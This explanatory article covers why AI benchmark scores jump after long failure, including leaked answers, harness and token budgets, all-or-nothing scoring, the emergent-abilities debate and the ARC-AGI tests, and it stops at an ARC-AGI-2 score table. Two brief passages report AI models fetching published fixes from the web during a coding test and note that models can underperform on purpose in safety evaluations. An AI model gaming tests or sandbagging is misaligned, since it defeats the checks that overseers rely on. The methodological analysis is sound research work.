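# What it means when AI models suddenly pass a test they had failed for years

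## What is a long-failed evaluation, and what could a sudden pass mean?

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Most public evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The models discussed here are mainly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then respond to requests by writing text, computer code or commands to other software.

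AI models failed some benchmarks for years, and designers built others, such as the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, to be hard for them. Scores on many of these benchmarks then rose quickly. A sudden pass is a rise from near the bottom of a test's scale to near the top within a few model releases. It may mean that models have gained the ability the test is meant to measure, but it can also come from leaked answers, training aimed at the test, or a change in how the testers ran it. The difference matters because companies and governments also test models for dangerous abilities, and they take a failing score on those tests as reassurance.

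### How a benchmark is built and scored

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and divides each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school math word problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference answer. About 81% of the benchmarks reviewed use exact match for at least part of the score.

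Makers of hard benchmarks often keep only questions that current models get wrong. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, contributors first put each question to several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models answered correctly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and expert reviewers chose the final set from those. A separate model marks the answers against the reference solutions. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% right and its o1 model 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design", attribute the few correct answers to noise, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A low score at launch is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions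 were chosen after similar models had failed them.

### Why a lasting failure impresses people

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. It is the main reason to take a long-failed test seriously. If people score 90% and models score 10%, the models seem to lack something that people have.

The human baseline is often less reliable than the model's score. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 reports introducing benchmarks in which a model answers questions about images. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and only one report gave a time limit for the people it tested. They then ran their own study on 960 items from ten of these benchmarks. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, accuracy rose to 81.0%. On one benchmark,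 the viewing conditions changed accuracy by 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse and 6 beat the people who had unlimited time, so whether a model counts as "human level" on these tests depends heavily on the viewing conditions.

Researchers sometimes conclude from one model's failure that AI in general cannot do a task. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Yet the median paper tested models well behind the best then available. The gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models a major version apart. Some failures therefore look long-lasting partly because researchers kept testing weaker models, though the audit does not show that stronger models would have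 passed, since nobody re-ran the tests.

### What can move a score

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, reached that state once several models scored above 90%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the idea into a number. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error (the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce):

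R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the top and fifth models score 92% and 90%. The formula, which deliberately discounts the size of large tests, gives a standard error of about 4 points, so R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model scores 80% instead, the index falls to about 0.002. The index can also be high when the best models all score near the bottom, because a benchmark that every model fails ranks models no better than one that every model passes. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it describes many long-failed tests.

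Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or near-copies of them in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair 500 real faults in public software, and the human repairs are also public. OpenAI released this version of the test in 2024 and stopped recommending it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated". Answers can also leak during the test. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, let models use the web while working on such repairs, and DeepSeek and Qwen fetched the published fix in 71% of trials. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off web access.

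A common defence is a held-out set, test items that the organisers keep from the public and from model developers. Humanity's Last Exam has one, so its organisers can check whether a model does worse on questions it could not have seen. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test data saturate about as much as public ones, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to establish whether keeping test data private makes a difference.

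The harness is the software that runs a model during a test and controls its input, memory and permitted actions. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that this 9.5-point gap is larger than the 4.9 points separating six leading models in a single harness. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models.

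Liu and Han are more sceptical. They ran seven models through three widely used harnesses and, as a control that most of the earlier comparisons lack, repeated runs with nothing changed. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did simply repeating the run. Some pairings of model and harness showed large effects, but the direction varied with the model. The largest difference they cite came from how fully a harness was connected to the benchmark. The same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. A new harness is therefore a better explanation of a sudden pass when the old one barely let the model attempt the task than when both worked properly.

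A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 attempts at building a circuit simulation, because it had used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens it passed 32 of 62. In four control attempts, the instructions still gave the lower limit but the software allowed the higher one. All four succeeded, so the limit the software enforced made the difference.

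Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, budget or extra training. How much it helps is hard to predict. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), increasing the reasoning budget from low to high raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23.6 points, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 varied by no more than 3.7 points across all settings. For this reason, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a measurement of one stated configuration, including the harness and budget, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model".

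Narrow optimisation is training or engineering aimed at one test's format, which raises the test score more than the underlying skill. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records of work in one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The scores of models without that training varied far less.

Transfer is the extent to which success on a test carries over to tasks outside it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle the same kind of problem with large numbers.

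### Four explanations of a sudden pass

When a model passes a test that its predecessors failed, the most useful next step is to give it a fresh version, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty written after the model's training ended. The four explanations for the pass predict different results on this new version.

| Explanation | Score on a fresh version, same format and set-up | What else to expect |
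|---|---|---|
| General gain in ability | Stays high | Other tests of the same skill rise too, including ones in unfamiliar formats |
| Leaked answers | Falls back towards the old level | The model does best on questions that were public longest |
| Training for the test | Stays high, or nearly so | The score drops when the format changes |
| Change in how the testers ran or scored it | Stays high | Older models also rise under the new set-up, and the new model sinks under the old one |

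A fresh version of the test can therefore expose leaked answers well, but it does little to separate the other three explanations. A model trained heavily on one style of puzzle will solve new puzzles in that style, and a larger token budget helps as much on new questions as on old ones. To detect these effects, testers have to vary the format or run the old and new models under identical conditions.

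In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of testing, Esposito and Zhang (2026) write a score as the sum of a system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. A general gain raises the quality term, while leaked answers and training for the test raise the bias term. A published score is only the total, so readers cannot work out the parts from it alone.

A sudden pass can have several causes at once. Suppose a new model scores 85% on a test where last year's model scored 5%. On a fresh version of the test it scores 60%, and on the fresh version with last year's token budget it scores 40%. If the fresh questions are equally hard, leaked answers account for 25 points and the larger budget for 20. The remaining 35 points come from real ability, practice with the format, or both. This split is rough because the causes interact. For example, a weaker model might have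 gained nothing from the larger budget.

The condition about equal difficulty is usually the hardest to meet. New benchmarks tend to be harder than the ones they replace, so a drop on a new test may reflect harder questions rather than a leak.

### How common the pattern is

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published up to August 2025 for their models on 52 reasoning benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as solved once any of these models reached 80% accuracy. By that standard, 27 of the 52 were solved.

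Age made most of the difference. Of the unsolved benchmarks, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Combined with the release years in the survey's own list, those shares give the following picture:

| Released | Benchmarks | Solved by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 |

The two older survivors, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test the understanding of video.

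Akhtar and colleagues found a similar proportion using a different measure, with 29 of 60 text benchmarks highly saturated on their index. The share rises with benchmark age much less than in the other study, from 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old to 54.5% of those over five, and the trend is not statistically significant. The two measures can disagree because a test can still distinguish the best models after scores pass the 80% mark, or stop distinguishing them well below it.

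The two studies show that benchmarks regularly go from hard to solved within a few years of release, but neither measures how fast scores rose, so they don't show sudden jumps. The survey also depends on what companies choose to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that reports on recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave out MMLU, and that a developer may omit a test because it is saturated or for strategic reasons.

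Deveci and Ataman report mixed evidence on why scores rise. When a model improved on one benchmark, it generally improved on others of the same type, which is consistent with a general gain in ability. Leaks could also produce some of this pattern, since the older tests are nearly all public. But strong scores in a field often dropped when a new and harder benchmark arrived, and Deveci and Ataman could not tell whether difficulty or earlier contamination was responsible. They lean towards doubting the reasoning ability behind the scores. Their data fit that view about as well as a simpler explanation, that models improved a great deal and the new tests were harder.

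### Failures can mislead too

A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability. The answer key may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The grading may also be faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected working solutions, which is roughly one task in six across the whole benchmark. A model may also run out of budget, as did the one that passed 1 circuit task in 48.

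For most benchmarks, a misleading failure does little harm beyond leading to a wrong prediction. It matters much more when a developer cites the failure as a reason to release a model, arguing that a model that cannot do something dangerous is safe even if it tries. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI for cyberattacks, argues that a developer's test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone with a better harness, more computing power or better ideas may get more out of it. Models can also underperform on purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

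## Why do scores stay near zero for years and then jump?

Models can improve steadily while their scores on a hard test barely move, and the scores can then climb within a few releases even though progress hasn't sped up. This is partly because of how testers grade answers and choose questions. Scores can also jump when developers change how they train models or when testers change how much text they let models write. Some jumps may come from abrupt changes inside the models, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how many do.

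### All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks

Many tests give credit only for a finished task. Suppose a task has n independent steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a task of 32 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right (p) | Chance of finishing all 32 steps (p³²) | Task length at which the model succeeds half the time |
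|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 steps |

If a task has 32 steps and a model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 90% halves the errors but adds only 3 points to the score, while going from 95% to 99% adds 53 points. A developer that halved the error rate per step with every release, starting from 20%, would see scores of roughly 0.1%, 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. The score would stay near zero for two releases and then rise quickly, even though the error rate halved each time.

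The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The task length H that a model completes with success rate s is about ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the model's accuracy on each step. The formula assumes that p stays constant, that the steps do not affect one another and that the model never corrects a mistake.

Real models don't fit these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it needed no outside knowledge and no plan. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half its runs within 15 turns.

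The models became less accurate as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers planted false answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made, and larger models were no more resistant to this. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right.

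Scores can jump when a model gets better at noticing and repairing its errors. If a model gets a step right on the first attempt with probability p, and catches and fixes a given mistake with probability r, its effective chance of getting the step right is p + (1 − p)r. A model with p = 90% that never repairs anything finishes 3% of 32-step tasks. If it fixes half its mistakes, the effective rate is 95% and it finishes 19%. If it fixes nine in ten, the rate is 99% and it finishes 72%, although its first attempts at each step are no better than before. Such a jump reflects a real gain in the ability to repair mistakes, but all-or-nothing scoring magnifies it.

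A single hard step can have the same effect. If a model gets each of 31 steps right 99% of the time and the remaining step right 2% of the time, it finishes about 1.5% of tasks. Once it learns that step as well as the others, it finishes 72%. Gradual improvement on every step can produce the same final scores, so testers have to record how far each attempt got to tell which happened.

### The debate over emergent abilities

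*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples in which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. It measures size by the computation used in training and by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

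One example is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault and proposed trying another. Google's larger PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change in design.

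Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such jumps come from how answers are scored. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability about pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, raising p from 50% to 90% lifts the exact-match score from 3% to 59%, while the number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

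"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring method causes the jump by marking the same GPT-3 answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, produced a jump on the longer answers, while counting wrong tokens produced a smooth rise. On a larger set of problems, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Small tests can miss this ability, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred.

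Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple-choice marking that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. The jumps in the multiple-choice scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the team used the Brier score instead, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns are from the correct answer.

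Gaps in size between the models tested can make a jump look more sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The largest model is about 13 times the size of the second largest, and no sizes in between were measured. Successive commercial releases leave similar gaps.

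Critics replied that a smooth measure can be the wrong one. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Counting wrong tokens treats this as a small error, although the answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translating from French and naming chemical elements, where scores jumped even under rules that give partial credit. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because partial credit for a translation still depends on matching runs of words. Wei and colleagues found that such scores can stay flat while the probability a model gives to the correct text is already rising.

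*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that some thresholds are real. The researchers trained models of several sizes and tracked pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of examination questions and two of school mathematics problems), the models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. The researchers then rescored the two examinations, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. On this smoother measure the threshold remained, but scores past it climbed gradually instead of jumping.

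*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests how both sides could be right. Developers start training from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can end very differently. The paper reports that the results of repeated runs fall into two clusters, failures and successes, even under a continuous measure of error. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, and the share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A company that trains one large model at each size would see a jump, even though the odds of success had been rising all along. The experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, so how much this matters for the most advanced models is unknown.

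If that account is right, averages over many models should look smooth, and they do in a study by Sun and Wang that Berti and colleagues describe. The study covered two collections, one of 1,186 models and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks, and found no sharp transition on any of them. Such averages would also hide jumps in individual models, so the result does not rule them out.

Later work mostly supports a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but that others appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, including the length and variety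 of the words the models produced.

GPT-3's jumps on multi-digit arithmetic and LaMDA's on the multiple-choice tasks, for example, disappear under a smooth measure, but the thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remain. Berti and colleagues also cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which a model was trained on a small, specialised source mixed into a large body of web text. The model learned almost no facts from the source until the source made up a large enough share of the mixture. This threshold also appeared in a continuous measure of loss.

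When a model suddenly passes a test, it helps to look for a finer measure before concluding that the ability appeared overnight. A finer measure might also have given some warning. But even if progress was smooth, the change in what the model can do may still matter a lot. For example, a user who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five right.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

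Test makers can also build a low starting score into a test by filtering out questions that models can already answer. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest example. Fewer than one in five of the attempts logged by Phan and colleagues produced a question that passed the filter. An exam made from all the attempted questions would probably have started with a much higher score.

TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, uses questions chosen to defeat GPT-3. According to Wei and colleagues, no version of GPT-3 beat random guessing on it, while the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher family scored more than 20 points above chance. A new model may do better on such a test partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the model the questions were chosen to defeat.

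On Humanity's Last Exam, differences between models' weaknesses explain little of the later rise. Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam on additional models, and none did well. Their highest score was 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini on the questions without images. On the full set, the best score in early 2025 was 8.0%, for o1. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools. The filter lowered the early scores, but it cannot explain why later models score so much higher.

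The early models answered from a prompt, while Claude Fable 5.2 could also use tools. The rise of 66 points therefore reflects both better models and the use of tools, and possibly leaks, because most of the questions are public. The result is also closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found faulty reference answers for about one in six of the physics questions it reviewed. Those were all multi-step physics problems, but if the whole exam had the same error rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%.

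Choosing questions that expose models' failures does not always produce a low starting score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are straightforward to solve, so a leading model's failure on them is surprising. The 18 models tested had high accuracy on a single try, but showed weaknesses when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. A question that one model fails because of an odd lapse may be easy for most others. Choosing questions that expose a weakness therefore lowers the starting score most when the leading models share that weakness.

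### New methods and larger budgets

A new training method can raise scores on many tests at once. The most important recent example is training models to reason at length by writing out intermediate steps before answering. In the running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, could do more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176.

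Some methods work only on large models. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out their reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Training models to follow written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Researchers who tried such a method early would have seen it fail, and might have concluded that models couldn't do the task.

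Reasoning uses tokens, so the token budget matters more as models rely more on reasoning. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the budget matters. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added existing results from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models.

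The set-up gave models far more room than usual. Each model made ten attempts at every task in the five main benchmarks, with a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in each attempt. In half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that the answer had been received.

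| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain from the larger budget (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks done by typed commands) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
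| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Some rows are more informative than others. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eightyfold, while the budgets for the two software benchmarks less than doubled, so the small gains on those two are unsurprising. On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench is the real exception, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

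Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from letting models answer more than once. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. On average, further answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each one was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. The larger figure is a fair measure of ability for work that can be checked along the way, such as code that either runs or fails. It is less fair for an exam, where candidates aren't told to try again after a wrong answer.

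These results suggest that a larger budget alone does not account for the increase from 8.0% to 74.2%. The researchers used a sample of 100 questions and no tools, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. Still, the average gain of about 12 points is less than a fifth of that increase.

The benefit of a larger budget also depends on the model's ability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while most of the later ones kept gaining. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks on which the researchers compared generations. They also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six, but needed fewer tokens per solution on only four.

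A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss progress for several releases. When testers raise the budget, the accumulated improvement looks like a sudden pass. FrontierMath's usual budget of 1 million tokens is ten times the original. Changing the harness can have a similar effect. A harness adapted to OpenAI's models contributed to the perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in November 2026.

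McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, because they used a single simple harness and did not tune it to each benchmark. Their method is also a good way to check a sudden pass. Running the old and new models over the same wide range of budgets separates the gain due to the new model from the gain due to a larger budget.

### A single pass mark

Even a short task can hide progress if it has a single pass mark. For example, if a program must run twice as fast as the original to pass, any smaller speedup scores zero, and speeding it up further after it passes doesn't raise the score.

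Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by re-scoring published runs from eight benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that have no perfect answer, so entrants compete for the best score. Because the original results are scores on a scale, the researchers could apply any pass mark to the same runs. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later, although they had to estimate many of the later dates.

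| How a run is marked | Earlier models scoring zero on every contest | Later models scoring zero on every contest | Groups the test can tell apart among the ten best later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if it reaches the median human | 9% | 0% | 1 |
| Pass if it reaches the contest winner | 89% | 73% | 2 |
| Graded score | 0% | 0% | 3 |

ALE-Bench looks like a test that almost every model fails when the pass mark is the contest winner's score. When the same runs are marked against the median human, five of the best models pass 39 of the 40 contests. Under the higher mark, a model could improve from poor to very good without scoring a point, and then pass many contests after a modest further gain.

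The graded score that Dong and colleagues propose compares a result J with a weak baseline and a strong human or expert reference:

score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

A run that matches the baseline scores 0 and one that matches the reference scores 1. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and the reference is an expert's version that runs four times faster. A model that makes the program twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. Runs that fail a basic validity check score 0, and the scale stops at 3 so that no single task can dominate the average.

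Some benchmarks already take detailed measurements but report only whether the model passed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test measures the running time but reports only whether it was within a limit. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this kind with four models and reported the measurements. Three of the models had the same number of passes. All their runs passed a portfolio optimisation task, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for each of the other two. With only three attempts per task, these runs are better evidence of differences on single tasks than of an overall ranking.

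Finer grading does not always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the graded score separated the best models less clearly than the existing pass marks did. The finding about high and low pass marks comes only from ALE-Bench. Many tasks also have no natural quantity to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a measurement with a limit, and the researchers found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a repair either passes the tests or fails them.

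## Were the ARC-AGI puzzles passed by reasoning, by training for them or by a change of set-up?

ARC-AGI is a series of three tests made up of visual puzzles and games that people can solve but AI models, for a time, could not. Models have now passed all three. Much of the improvement came with models that reason at length before answering. Practice on similar puzzles probably helped on the first two tests. On the third, the highest scores also depended on a change of harness.

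### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule, such as filling in every closed outline, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, and the test-taker gets two attempts.

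Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, because a system with enough training data can do well on familiar tasks without learning anything on the spot. People wrote each task by hand, with its own rule, so that nobody could prepare for a particular puzzle. Each task gives only a handful of examples, which leaves little room for finding statistical patterns. Test-takers need only the knowledge that children usually have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and between them solved every one.

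The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, runs the tests and a yearly contest. It publishes some tasks and keeps the rest in two sets, one semi-private and one fully private. To test commercial models, it has to send the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so some could leak. It reserves the fully private tasks for the contest, where entries run without internet access.

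### The jump on ARC-AGI-1

For years, making language models larger hardly changed their ARC-AGI scores. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got about 5% in 2024. Specialised programs did better. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third test, reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers.

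In December 2024, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize first put the cost of the lower-scoring run at about $20 a task and later at $200. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists as one of its differences from the version OpenAI later sold.

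In *ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet and his colleagues credit o1 and o3 with the first signs of fluid intelligence in language models, meaning the ability to work through unfamiliar problems. Their best evidence is that, in March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning at length, so size and extra training text alone cannot explain the jump in scores.

Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model on ARC puzzles and used an unusually large amount of computation on each answer. The rules allowed training on the public puzzles, since ARC Prize publishes them to teach the format and basic concepts. But that training makes it unclear how much of the score came from practice with this kind of puzzle.

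The released o3 provided a partial check. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, though the training data probably included some of the material from the web. In April 2025 ARC Prize scored the model at 41% on the low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting it answered only 37 of 100 tasks before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize excluded the result because the tasks it answered first tended to be the easy ones.

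A model without direct training on the puzzles therefore kept about 48 of the 82 points by which o3-preview's best score exceeded GPT-4o's. The other 34 points are harder to attribute to a cause because OpenAI not only left out the ARC tasks but also changed the model, cut the computation available to it and tuned it for chat, and nobody has tested those changes separately.

### What a tiny model can do

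In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. As Chollet and colleagues describe it, the model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It trained only on puzzles, without the general text that language models train on.

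Other small systems have done similar things. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is even smaller, with 76,000 parameters, and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

These systems solved puzzles whose solutions they had never seen, so they did not memorise the answers. But they cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 does not require general ability. A likely reason, given by Vakde, is that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears somewhere in the training puzzles. A system can learn those concepts and then search for the right combination.

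The released o3 scored only 8 points higher on ARC than the Tiny Recursive Model, and the two scores alone don't show which system was general. o3's result is better evidence of general reasoning because the same model also did well at mathematics and programming.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the price of refinement

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first test, but a task may combine several rules or require applying one rule after another. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 on the first test. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

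| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium reasoning | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement loop | 54% | $31 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | not given |

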